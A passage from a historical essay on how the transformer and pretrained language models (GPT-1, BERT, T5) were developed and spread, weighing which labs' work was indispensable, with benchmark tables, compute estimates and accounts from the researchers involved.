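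None of these parts came from OpenAI. Two of its founders had contributed to earlier work, published about a year before OpenAI existed: Ilya Sutskever helped build one of the first neural translators at Google in 2014, and Diederik Kingma co-invented Adam, the procedure the Google team used to adjust its model's parameters. DeepMind has a slightly better claim to have contributed. Its ByteNet was a serious competitor, and Vaswani and colleagues thanked ByteNet's lead author, Nal Kalchbrenner, for his comments on their paper. But a competing model and some comments are a much smaller contribution than one of the transformer's parts, and Facebook was pursuing the same convolutional approach as ByteNet.

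### Schmidhuber's claim for 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, dates the transformer's origin to 26 years before the Google paper. In a technical report of March 1991 from Munich, he described a "slow" neural network that learns to set the parameters of a second, "fast" one while the second is in use. In June 2026 he repeated the claim in a long essay in which he calls this a first kind of transformer. David Ha, of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wrote an approving preface. (One of the transformer's eight authors, Llion Jones, co-founded Sakana.)

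The mathematical connection is real. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that one version of the old design does the same computation as self-attention without the softmax. The three-word example shows why. Leave out the softmax and the scaling, and the output for "herself" is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its raw score:

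4 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 4) + 2 × (1, 1) = (18, 6)

There is another way to get this result. As each word comes in, multiply every entry of its value by every entry of its key, which gives a small matrix, and add the matrix to a running total *W*:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

After three words, *W* has the rows (9, 0) and (1, 4). Multiplying it by the query (2, 1) gives (9×2 + 0×1, 1×2 + 4×1) = (18, 6) again. *W* is the fast network of 1991, and the slow network learns to produce the keys and values that program it.

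The shortcut fails with the softmax, because each weight then depends on *e* raised to the power of a dot product, and no running total of this size can reproduce that exactly for every possible query. The transformer has to keep all the keys and values, which takes more memory but preserves each word separately. In *W*, the words share a fixed space. With keys of length two, the matrix can keep only two keys fully separate, and the example has already put three into it. Schlag and colleagues pointed out this limit on the memory of attention without softmax. The equivalence therefore applies to a simpler relative of the 2017 mechanism and doesn't cover heads, position vectors or the rest of the network.

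Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* rejects Schmidhuber's claim that the term first appeared in a 1992 paper of his, because the paper does not contain the word. The article grants that his ideas were very similar, but finds no evidence that they influenced the Montreal group and adds that he did not make them work. akmaier is more generous in *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article written with some help from AI. It accepts the 1991 work as an ancestor and notes that Schmidhuber did write of learned "spotlights of attention" in 1993. It credits the Google team with finding a combination of scaled attention, heads, position information, normalisation and training methods that suited the hardware and worked on real text. The transformer's authors do not seem to have replied to Schmidhuber publicly.

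For the question of timing, whether anybody used the 1991 work matters more than who deserves the credit. Bahdanau's account, which Turing Post reproduces, suggests that the Montreal group did not use it. As an intern looking for a way round the bottleneck, he remembered how his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts in translation exercises at school. He turned that into a softmax and a weighted average, which worked at the first attempt. Bengio supplied the word "attention" late in the writing. If that is right, two groups found closely related mechanisms independently, which is some evidence that the discovery did not depend on any one group. But 23 years separate them. Bahdanau thinks the idea was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough, and Schmidhuber also stresses how expensive computing was in 1991.

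### How eight people at Google built it

The transformer's inventors later said that the project began with work on search. In 2012 Uszkoreit joined a Google team that was trying to answer users' questions directly on the results page, and around 2014 he began to think that self-attention could replace recurrent networks. The decomposable attention model was his first success with it. His co-authors went on to use the method in Google's products, while he wanted to try it on something bigger. Many colleagues were sceptical, and so was his father, a well-known computational linguist.

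In 2016 Uszkoreit had lunch with Illia Polosukhin, whose group needed a model that could answer a search query within milliseconds. Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Ashish Vaswani, who had written his doctorate on machine translation and was looking for a large project at Google Brain, heard about it and joined them. The three wrote a design document that already had "Transformers" in its title. They describe their aims as speed, better answers and better translation, and don't mention the dangers of AI.

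In a footnote to the paper, the eight authors set out who did what and described their contributions as equal:

- Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test it.
- Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first models.
- Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled dot products, the multiple heads and the position vectors that need no training.
- Niki Parmar built, tuned and tested a great many variants.
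- Llion Jones wrote the initial code, made the trained model run efficiently and drew the pictures of the attention weights.
- Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern from Toronto, wrote the software library that replaced the initial code and sped up the research.

Uszkoreit recalls that the project's early models were about as good as the best alternatives to LSTMs but no better than LSTMs themselves, and the work stalled. Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, joined in 2017 because he happened to walk past a lively conversation about the project in a corridor. He found recurrent networks irritating and wanted them replaced. He wrote his own version of the code from scratch, and the results improved greatly.

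The team then spent the spring removing and swapping components to see which ones helped, with a conference deadline on 19 May. According to Gomez, the final design came from very fast trial and error. He remembers the model behaving strangely at one point because they had applied the mask wrongly. The participants gave these accounts several years later, after the paper had made them famous, and may have embellished details such as the chance meeting in a corridor. But the 2017 footnote confirms the main point, since it credits Shazeer with three of the features that distinguish the transformer from earlier uses of self-attention.

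### What the team measured

The team tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks, with 4.5 million pairs of sentences for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They trained the larger of their two models, which had 213 million parameters, for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The model scored 28.4 BLEU on German and 41.8 on French.

| Model | Built at | German BLEU | French BLEU | Cost, German | Cost, French |
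|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | Google | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | Facebook | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | Google | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | Facebook | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | Google | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Google | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

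The big model improved English-to-German translation substantially, beating the best earlier ensemble by two BLEU points with less than a third of the training compute. However, it used no less compute than the best single models, and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. The base model is stronger evidence of efficiency, because it beat every previously published model and ensemble after twelve hours of training, with about a third of the compute used for ConvS2S.

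On French, by contrast, the big model took between a fifth and a seventh as much compute to train as the best earlier single models, but its lead in quality was smaller, and the base model did worse than every rival in the table. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and the table of results, but as 41.0 in one passage of the text. Either score is a record for a single model, but only 41.8 beats the Facebook ensemble.

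Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute used to train each model by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU type, which was 9.5 trillion operations a second for the P100. Three and a half days on eight P100s comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. These estimates are accurate enough to separate models that differ by a factor of five, but not to rank those that differ by ten or twenty per cent.

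The paper's only evidence that the transformer was good for anything except translation came from a test on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little tuning, it scored 92.7, against 93.3 for the best specialised system. The team announced plans to extend it to images, audio and video, and Vaswani and Uszkoreit remember thinking they had found something general, but Google was slow to build on it. The models were tiny by later standards. Training GPT-3 took about 13,000 times as much compute as training the big transformer of 2017.

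### How close others were in 2017

Facebook's ConvS2S was the closest to the transformer of the designs from outside Google. It used no recurrence, trained on all the positions of a sentence in parallel, marked word order with position vectors and used attention between the decoder and the encoder. The remaining step was to replace the convolutions with self-attention, which groups in Edinburgh, Montreal and elsewhere had already described in print. All of this was public about a month before the Google paper.

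Money was not much of an obstacle either. A university could afford eight GPUs for three and a half days, though the many failed variants must have used far more computing time. The hardware did not have to be new. "Attention Is All You Need" assumes 3.7 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's K40, a chip from 2013. At that speed, eight K40s would have trained the base model in about 31 hours and the big one in nine days, if memory had allowed. So chips were no longer holding the transformer back once Bahdanau and colleagues had published in September 2014. This counts a little against Bahdanau's view that the idea only needed the hardware, at least for the step from attention to the transformer. Some of the delay came from parts that did not exist yet, such as the rescaling method from Toronto, which appeared in July 2016. The Google paper followed quickly, eleven months later.

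Yet no other group is known to have published the full design in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention. A team with a similar unpublished model would have had good reason to mention it since, because people in the field still argue about reports from 1991. The lack of any such claim is fairly good evidence that nobody was within a few weeks of the same result. It is weaker evidence about who might have got there in 2018 or 2019, because everyone else could use the design once the paper was out.

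Having all the parts also didn't guarantee that someone would see they belonged together. Bahdanau knew attention as well as anyone, but he has said that he lacked the foresight to make it the core operation of a network. He saw the point as soon as he read "Attention Is All You Need" and told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. Uszkoreit did think of making attention central, but his team could not beat the LSTM until Shazeer rewrote the code. Another group might well have tried self-attention on its own, got the same middling results and gone back to convolutions.

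How long the transformer would have been delayed depends on whether we imagine removing only its eight inventors or all of Google. If the eight had worked on other things, Google would still have had much of the closest work, including the recurrent translator that the transformer had to beat, as well as the decomposable attention model's other authors. Without Google, Facebook and the universities would have had to find the design with fewer of the relevant people, and a delay of anywhere from several months to two or three years would fit the evidence. The shorter end seems more likely for a network that trains in parallel and translates about as well, since Facebook nearly had one. The longer end is more plausible for the transformer itself, which used self-attention where everyone else still used recurrence or convolution.

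## From translation to pretrained language models: GPT-1, BERT and T5

Most language tasks have fewer labelled examples than translation. Pretraining makes up for the shortage in tasks such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, where there may be only 25,000 labelled reviews to train on.

OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, four months before Google's BERT. GPT-1 was the first published transformer to be pretrained and then fine-tuned for a wide range of tasks. A safety-motivated lab was therefore ahead at this step, so whether the step was overdetermined depends partly on whether Google's researchers needed OpenAI's example.

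### Pretraining before the transformer

In the mid-2010s most language software started with pretrained word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. Each word had a single vector, regardless of context. Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, illustrate the drawback with "open a bank account" and "on the river bank", where "bank" gets the same vector in both phrases.

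In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015), at Google, pretrained a whole network instead of only word vectors. They trained an LSTM either to predict the next word of a text or to read the text into one vector and reproduce it from that vector. They then used the resulting parameters as the starting point for training the network to classify documents. On IMDB film reviews, an LSTM that started from random parameters got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. Pretraining by reproduction lowered the error to 7.24%, just below the previous record of 7.42%. Pretraining by next-word prediction did a little worse, with an error that Dai and Le give as 7.64% in a table and 8.98% in the text.

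Dai and Le also found that more unlabelled text helped. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the error was 20.3% without outside text, 18.6% after pretraining on IMDB reviews, and 16.7% after pretraining on 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon. The best rival system reached 14.6%, but it relied on human labels for 215,154 additional phrases. Dai and Le's method already had much of the later recipe, but they mostly pretrained on the same kind of writing as the task instead of general text, and they lacked a network that could make use of far more text.

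Few people followed them at first. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), by a team that included Le and another Google researcher, Peter Liu, extended the method to networks that produce text. In a passage that must come from a later revision, because it cites a 2017 paper, the team still counted Dai and Le's work and a paper by Alec Radford of OpenAI "amongst the rare studies" showing that pretraining helped.

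Interest grew in early 2018, when two groups without a safety mission published strong results within weeks of each other. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a small organisation that teaches machine learning, and Sebastian Ruder, then a doctoral student in Ireland, described their method, ULMFiT, in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). They pretrained a three-layer LSTM on Wikipedia, continued the training on text from the task at hand, and then trained it to classify. In that last stage, a few thousand labelled examples can overwrite what the network learned from Wikipedia, so Howard and Ruder adjusted the final layer first and brought in the others one at a time, with smaller changes to the earlier layers. The same network beat specialised systems on six classification tasks and cut the error on the IMDB reviews to 4.6%.

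The other method, ELMo, came from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), Matthew Peters and colleagues trained one LSTM to predict each next word and another to predict each previous word. For every word in a sentence, they combined the numbers from all the layers of both networks into a new vector, so "bank" got a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about money. Other researchers could feed these vectors into their existing systems. Doing so improved the best results on every task the team tried, and in some cases cut errors by a fifth.

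### A transformer without an encoder

ULMFiT and ELMo both used LSTMs, although the transformer had been public for more than half a year. Meanwhile, Google Brain had adapted the transformer to write long texts. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) gave a program the sources behind a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. The program first selected the most relevant passages, then used a transformer to turn them into prose. The team included two of the transformer's eight inventors, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser.

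To handle thousands of words of source text, Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder. They joined the source passages and the finished article into one sequence and trained a decoder to predict each token from the ones before it. OpenAI used a network with the same structure five months later, but the Google team trained theirs for a single task and did not try to transfer what it had learned to others.

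### GPT-1

Radford was interested in this kind of learning before he joined OpenAI. In 2015, while at a start-up called indico, he and two colleagues, one of them at Facebook, trained a network to generate images and reused part of it to classify other images. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* traces the GPT models back to that work and to an April 2017 paper in which Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a variant of the LSTM to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. They found that a single number inside the network tracked whether the review was favourable.

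The transformer came out two months later. Sutskever knew its inventors from his time at Google, and suggested that Radford work with it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary on a feature by the journalist Steven Levy, Sutskever saw the design's value immediately. Radford told Levy that he then made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years. Radford seems to have had unusual freedom at OpenAI. The Boston Globe (2023) quotes Greg Brockman as saying the lab was "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted". None of these accounts connects the project to AI safety.

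OpenAI described GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever. The model is a twelve-layer decoder with about 117 million parameters, half as many as the big translation model of 2017. In pretraining, it learned to predict each token from the ones to its left by lowering its average error over the whole text. The text came from about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels, according to a passage from Levy's feature quoted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs.

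Fine-tuning required almost no change to the network. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the software joins "Anna hurt herself" and "Anna is unharmed" with a separator and runs them through the model. It then multiplies the vector at the final position by a small new matrix to get three scores, for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". The vector has 768 entries, so the matrix has 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters. Training adjusts these along with all the other parameters, which start from their pretrained values. For a multiple-choice question, the software joins the passage to each answer in turn and compares the scores. The team also kept training the model on next-token prediction during fine-tuning, at half weight, which helped on the larger datasets but not on the smaller ones.

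GPT-1 set records on nine of the twelve datasets the team tried. On GLUE, a collection of nine tests of English understanding with a combined score out of 100, it reached 72.8, beating the previous record of 68.9. The team also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. Over eight tasks, the full system averaged 74.7, an LSTM with the same pretraining averaged 69.1, and a transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. By this comparison, the older idea, pretraining, contributed far more than the new network. The comparison may even overstate the transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had a single layer and those in ULMFiT and ELMo had more.

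| Work | Date | Made at | Network | First trained to | Reused for other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Le | Nov 2015 | Google | LSTM | Predict or reproduce text | Whole network |
| ULMFiT | Jan 2018 | fast.ai | LSTM | Predict the next word | Whole network |
| Liu and colleagues | Jan 2018 | Google | Transformer decoder | Write Wikipedia articles | No |
| ELMo | Feb 2018 | Allen Institute, Univ. of Washington | Two LSTMs | Predict the next and previous words | Its vectors only |
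| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | OpenAI | Transformer decoder | Predict the next token | Whole network |

Every entry in the last row has a precedent in a row above it. The new contributions were the combination, the evidence that it worked, and the demonstration that one network could handle classification, comparison and multiple choice with changes only to the layout of the input.

### BERT and the hidden words

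*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) started from a limitation of GPT-1, which can represent a word using only the text before it. In "Sam sat on the bank and watched the river", GPT-1 cannot use "river" to represent the meaning of "bank", because "river" comes later. ELMo used context from both directions, but it processed each direction in a separate network and combined the results only afterwards.

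Letting every position attend to every other solves this but makes the training task trivial. In the first layer, the vector for "river" would take in information about "bank". In the second layer, the position of "bank" would get that information back from "river". The network could then predict every word perfectly without learning anything about English.

BERT solved this by hiding words. The software replaces "bank" with a placeholder, giving "Sam sat on the ▁▁ and watched the river", and the network must predict the missing word from the words on both sides. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a left-to-right model given only "Sam sat on the" might assign "bank" a probability of 0.01, for an error of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. With "and watched the river" included, the probability might be 0.4, for an error of about 0.9. Training then strengthens the connections between "river" and the gap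 that improved the guess.

A network that had learned to respond only to placeholders would do badly on real tasks, where the placeholder never occurs. To reduce this problem, Devlin and colleagues used the placeholder for only some of the tokens to be predicted. Of every 1,000 tokens, the software picks 150 at random for prediction. It replaces about 120 of them with the placeholder and 15 with random words, and leaves 15 unchanged. The error counts only the 150 chosen positions, whereas GPT-1 learns from all 1,000, so BERT learns less from each pass over the text. According to Devlin, training took slightly longer to converge but gave better results almost from the start.

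BERT's second pretraining task was to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. BERT trained on 800 million words of books, from the same collection that OpenAI had used, and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The smaller version had 12 layers and 110 million parameters, a size the team chose to match GPT-1 so that people could compare the two. The larger version had 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

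| System | Does one sentence follow from another? (392,000 examples) | Is a sentence grammatical? (8,500) | Small version of the first task (2,500) | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before GPT-1 | 80.6 | 35.0 | 61.7 | 74.0 |
| ELMo with attention | 76.4 | 36.0 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-1 | 82.1 | 45.4 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.6 | 52.1 | 66.4 | 79.6 |
| BERT, larger | 86.7 | 60.5 | 70.1 | 82.1 |

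These GLUE results leave out one problematic test. The first row combines the best earlier result on each task, so no single earlier system had done that well overall. GPT-1 beat that row by about one point on average but did worse on the task with only 2,500 labelled examples. The smaller BERT beat GPT-1 by four and a half points. The larger BERT got 80.5 on the official scoring.

BERT also did well at finding the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. On the standard test, SQuAD, which scores the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, seven BERT models combined scored 93.2, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier entry and 91.2 for people. On a harder version in which some questions have no answer, BERT scored 83.1, five points above the previous best but below the human score of 89.5. The Allen Institute had published another test that August, in which a system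 chooses the likeliest continuation of a scene. BERT scored 86.3, GPT-1 78.0, and the best system based on ELMo 59.2. *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times report on BERT, opened with the Allen Institute's work.

To find out where the improvement came from, the Google team trained versions of the smaller BERT without some of its features. One version, which read text only from left to right, was close to a copy of GPT-1 trained on BERT's larger collection of text.

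| Version | Following from | Matching question and answer | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Finding answers (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without the second task | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right, without the second task | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

Reading in both directions made little difference to judging sentiment, but it raised scores by nine points for recognising paraphrases and ten for finding answers. The ten-point gap overstates the advantage, because the left-to-right version's score for finding answers rose to 84.9 when the team added an LSTM that read in both directions on top of it.

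The first column also suggests that the extra text made little difference. GPT-1 scored 82.1 on that task, and the left-to-right copy, which was trained on four times as many words, got the same score. The two figures come from different sets of test questions, but BERT's scores on those two sets differ by only 0.2. So at least on this task, BERT's lead over GPT-1 at equal size came from the Google team's own ideas.

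### T5: every task as text

A year later, another Google group tried to find out which of the many variations on pretraining mattered. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), by Colin Raffel and colleagues, introduced T5. The team again included Peter Liu. BERT needed a new output layer for each kind of task, whereas T5 takes in text and produces text for every task. The input begins with a few words specifying the task, such as "translate English to German". To judge a sentence's grammar, the model writes "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and to rate how similar two sentences are, it writes a number such as "3.8". Because the same network and training procedure could handle every task, the group could change one part of the method at a time and measure the effect on dozens of tasks.

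The T5 team built its pretraining dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), from a public archive of web pages. They kept only lines that ended in proper punctuation, and discarded pages with placeholder text, computer code or words from a list of obscenities. They also removed duplicate passages. This left about 750 gigabytes of fairly natural English.

Raffel and colleagues used the full transformer, with both encoder and decoder, and trained it to restore short stretches of missing text. It averaged about 83 on GLUE, compared with about 74 for a decoder trained only to predict the next token, as GPT-1 was. Letting the decoder attend in both directions within the input and training it to restore missing text raised its average to about 82. They tested only networks about the size of the smaller BERT, so they could not tell whether the ranking would hold for much larger ones.

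The T5 team found that how words were hidden during training made little difference, while model size mattered a great deal. They trained five models, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the largest more than thirty times the size of the larger BERT. The models set records on 18 of 24 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the largest scored 88.9, close to the human score of 89.8. None set a record in translation, probably in part because their pretraining text, C4, was almost entirely English. Devlin wrote that improvements "(unfortunately)" seemed to come mostly from more expensive models and more data.

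### Did Google need GPT-1?

GPT-1 certainly influenced Google's BERT. Devlin and colleagues named GPT-1 in the first lines of their paper, along with ELMo, and presented BERT as an improvement on it. They used the same collection of books and fine-tuned in much the same way. They also copied the activation function in GPT-1's layers and credited OpenAI for it. By their own description, the smaller BERT was almost identical to GPT-1 except for which positions could attend to which. The four months between the two papers were enough time to see GPT-1, have the idea for BERT and carry it out, given that pretraining BERT took four days on Google's own chips.

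But a Google team that already had a half-finished pretrained transformer in June 2018 would probably have done many of the same things. Matching the size of GPT-1, the obvious rival, made sense either way. Devlin does not seem to have said publicly when or why the project began, which would settle the matter. In his lectures he goes through Dai and Le, ELMo and GPT-1 in order, then explains the problem with reading text in only one direction. This teaches students how the ideas relate, but he may have come to them in a different order.

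Google could also have reached BERT without OpenAI's work. Kenton Lee, BERT's third author, had co-written ELMo, which had already shown how much pretraining in both directions could do. Google had been pretraining networks for language since 2015 and had its own decoder-only transformer by January 2018. In August, Google researchers including Llion Jones, another of the transformer's inventors, published a language model with 64 transformer layers and 235 million parameters, twice as many as GPT-1. They trained it to predict characters and did not fine-tune it for other tasks. The gap-filling exercise dates from a 1953 readability test, and researchers in Israel had trained LSTMs on something similar in 2016.

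The Allen Institute was also close. After ELMo, Peters and three colleagues wrote *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, in which they replaced ELMo's LSTMs with other networks, including one built on self-attention like the transformer. They published it in August 2018, but the conference deadline was in May, so they had very likely begun before GPT-1 appeared. They used the networks as they had used ELMo, to produce vectors for other systems, and did not fine-tune them, though ULMFiT had shown how to do that in January. Combining the self-attention network with ULMFiT's fine-tuning would have produced something much like GPT-1.

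OpenAI depended on this work. Howard later recalled Radford telling him in 2018 that the ULMFiT paper was a revelation and that he had started on GPT right after reading it. Howard is recalling praise for his own method, and Sutskever's earlier suggestion about the transformer also deserves credit. Both influences fit the dates, since the transformer came from Google in 2017 and the fine-tuning method from fast.ai the next winter. *The Illustrated BERT, ELMo, and co. (How NLP Cracked Transfer Learning)*, a widely read tutorial, describes BERT as building on ideas that had been "bubbling up" among language researchers, and GPT-1 built on them too.

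The combination was not obvious. Two and a half years passed between Dai and Le's paper and GPT-1, although many people at Dai and Le's company could have followed it up. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 language researchers about the period, and several remembered being unimpressed by the transformer. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, recalled colleagues deciding in the summer of 2017 that it was "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford also missed its importance, and thinks it took "additional visionary people, like the BERT team" to bring it out. Still, most of the delay came before February 2018. By then ULMFiT and ELMo had shown that pretraining worked on many tasks, which gave researchers a strong reason to try it with the best network available, and at least two groups did so within months.

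Without GPT-1, BERT might have come out when it did or up to half a year later. A delay of more than a year would be surprising, because the Allen Institute and Google would both have had to stop when they were close to the result. BERT's timing matters because most researchers learned about pretrained transformers from BERT, whose code and trained models Google released. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer also dates the reuse of transformers across tasks from BERT. Quanta Magazine calls GPT the "lesser-known" of the two.

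The case for OpenAI's importance is stronger if the outcome in question is a model that writes. BERT fills gaps in text and is poorly suited to composing it. Devlin notes that a model must work in one direction to assign proper probabilities to a whole text, and adds, "We don't care about this." Others at Google did care, including Liu and Shazeer, so Google could have developed a model like GPT-1. But the evidence from BERT in 2018 and T5 a year later favoured other designs for a lab that judged models by tests of understanding. OpenAI kept to next-token prediction after Google had beaten it on those tests, and that decision is harder to attribute to the general state of the field than GPT-1 is.

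## How the design spread through papers, code and people

Google published the transformer's equations, layer sizes and training settings in June 2017, and put working code online a week later. A lab that can copy a design for free doesn't need to invent it, and when several labs share a design, the others can continue the work if one disappears. So the transformer's easy spread helps show how much AI progress depended on any single lab.

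Four routes of diffusion matter here:

- **Open publication.** The makers release the thing itself, as Google did with BERT's code and trained parameters.
- **Replication.** Outsiders train their own copy of an existing model and get nearly the same performance, say within two percentage points on the same tests. Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere did this with the 2017 translation model.
- **Incremental research.** Outsiders change an existing method a little and get something at least as good. Facebook's RoBERTa, an improved BERT, is an example.
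- **Multiple discovery.** Two groups reach the same idea independently, often after reading the same earlier work. In spring 2019 a team at Baidu and another at Tsinghua University and Huawei each published a version of BERT with added knowledge of people, places and things. The papers came out within a month of each other, and both teams had named their model ERNIE.

When people discover an idea independently, nothing spreads between them, but their discoveries are the best evidence that the idea would have been found without one of them. Models can also spread through leaks or theft, though nobody needed to steal the transformer.

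### Code that anyone could run

Tensor2tensor, the library that Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez had written for the transformer project, became public on 19 June 2017. Kaiser (2017) reported in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library* that a small transformer trained on one GPU for one day scored 24.9 BLEU on English-to-German translation. GNMT, Google's earlier recurrent translator, had scored 24.6 after a day on 96 GPUs, so a student with one good graphics card could now match it on this test.

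The library also contained the settings that had worked for the Google team and scripts to prepare the standard datasets. Researchers with a new idea could replace the body of the network and keep the rest of the program. Nearly all the core contributors were at Google, though Kaiser's list includes Nal Kalchbrenner, who had led the work on DeepMind's ByteNet.

Working from the paper alone was harder. Rush (2018), in *The Annotated Transformer*, wrote that people considered the design quite difficult to implement correctly. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, took the text of the Google paper and put a working program between its paragraphs, about 400 lines in all. In one place he warned readers that the setup was very important. It was the learning rate, which determines how far each training step shifts the parameters:

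*rate* = *d*^(−0.5) · min(*step*^(−0.5), *step* · 4000^(−1.5))

With *d* = 512, the learning rate is about 0.00007 at step 400, rises to 0.0007 at step 4,000, and then falls slowly to about 0.00014 at step 100,000, when training of the base model ends. The Google paper gives the formula, but it looks like a minor detail, and someone who built the network correctly but ignored the formula could easily get poor results. Rush's program included a warning about this.

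OpenNMT, a translation toolkit that the Harvard group helped write, reached 26.9 BLEU with some additional features, compared with 27.3 for Google's base model. The 28.4 in Rush's post is the big model's score. Rush presented the work at a workshop in July 2018 and said that most papers contain enough detail for replication, but that good results may still be hard to get.

Facebook released its own toolkit, fairseq, with its convolutional translator in 2017 and later added the transformer. By June 2018, its researchers could match the 28.4 BLEU of Google's big model in under five hours on eight GPUs, while Google had needed three and a half days. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic explain much of the speedup, but Facebook had clearly mastered a rival's design within a year.

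Google released BERT's code and trained parameters on 31 October 2018. Google had already paid for pretraining, the expensive stage, so anyone could download the model and fine-tune it on one GPU in a few hours. OpenAI had also released GPT-1's code and parameters, but BERT spread further, probably mainly because it scored better on tests of language understanding.

Google's program required TensorFlow, Google's own software for training networks, but many academics preferred Facebook's PyTorch. On 17 November 2018 Hugging Face, then a small New York start-up, released a PyTorch version. PyPI's *PyTorch Pretrained Bert* describes it as an "op-for-op" reimplementation, meaning it reproduces Google's program operation by operation. The release included a script to convert parameters trained with Google's software.

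This grew into a general library. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) based the structure of its code on tensor2tensor and Google's BERT program, and added a public collection to which users could upload models. By the middle of 2020 the collection held 2,097 models, and over 400 outsiders had contributed to the library. Loading a model took two lines of code. The Allen Institute used the collection to distribute SciBERT, a BERT for scientific papers. Plotly, a company that makes dashboards, found a ready-made model there for summarising documents and used it without doing any research of its own.

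The designs that the library supported in 2020 roughly show who was building on the transformer. Wolf and colleagues list fifteen entries. Google had a part in seven, Facebook in four, and Microsoft, the Allen Institute and Hugging Face itself account for three more. OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 share the remaining entry, and DeepMind has none. Fourteen of the fifteen therefore came from labs without a safety mission, whichever list of safety-motivated labs one uses. This count doesn't measure the importance of each design, and GPT-2 was one of the most popular models in the collection.

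According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), daily installations of its library rose from 20,000 at the time of version 4 (November 2020) to more than 3 million in December 2025, and total installations passed 1.2 billion. These figures include automatic installations by other programs, so they are a poor guide to how many people use the library. The company's model counts are also imprecise. It reports growth from roughly 1,000 models at the time of version 4 to more than 750,000 by late 2025, but Wolf and colleagues had reported about twice the earlier figure a few months before version 4 came out.

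Google's software fared less well than its transformer design. Tensor2Tensor is in maintenance mode, and its PyPI page directs users to a successor called Trax. Hugging Face has dropped support for Google's TensorFlow to concentrate on PyTorch.

Nearly all of these tools would still have appeared if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed. The first ones depended on Google, which also created BERT, the model Hugging Face converted.

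### Improving on BERT, and putting it to work

Most of the papers that followed BERT were incremental. Baidu's ERNIE, in April 2019, addressed a weakness in how BERT handled Chinese. Google's Chinese version was trained to predict single hidden characters. A network can fill in the middle character of 哈尔滨 (Harbin) from the other two without having learned anything about the city. Baidu hid the whole name, so the network had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, such as a mention of the province whose capital is Harbin. The change improved results on five Chinese tasks.

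XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, came out that June. To get rid of BERT's placeholder, its inventors trained the network to predict the words of a sentence in random order. In "Sam sat on the bank and watched the river", it might have to predict "bank" from "Sam", "watched" and "river" one time, and from "sat", "on" and "the" another. Over many such orders, it learned to use the words on both sides. XLNet beat BERT on twenty tasks, often by a lot.

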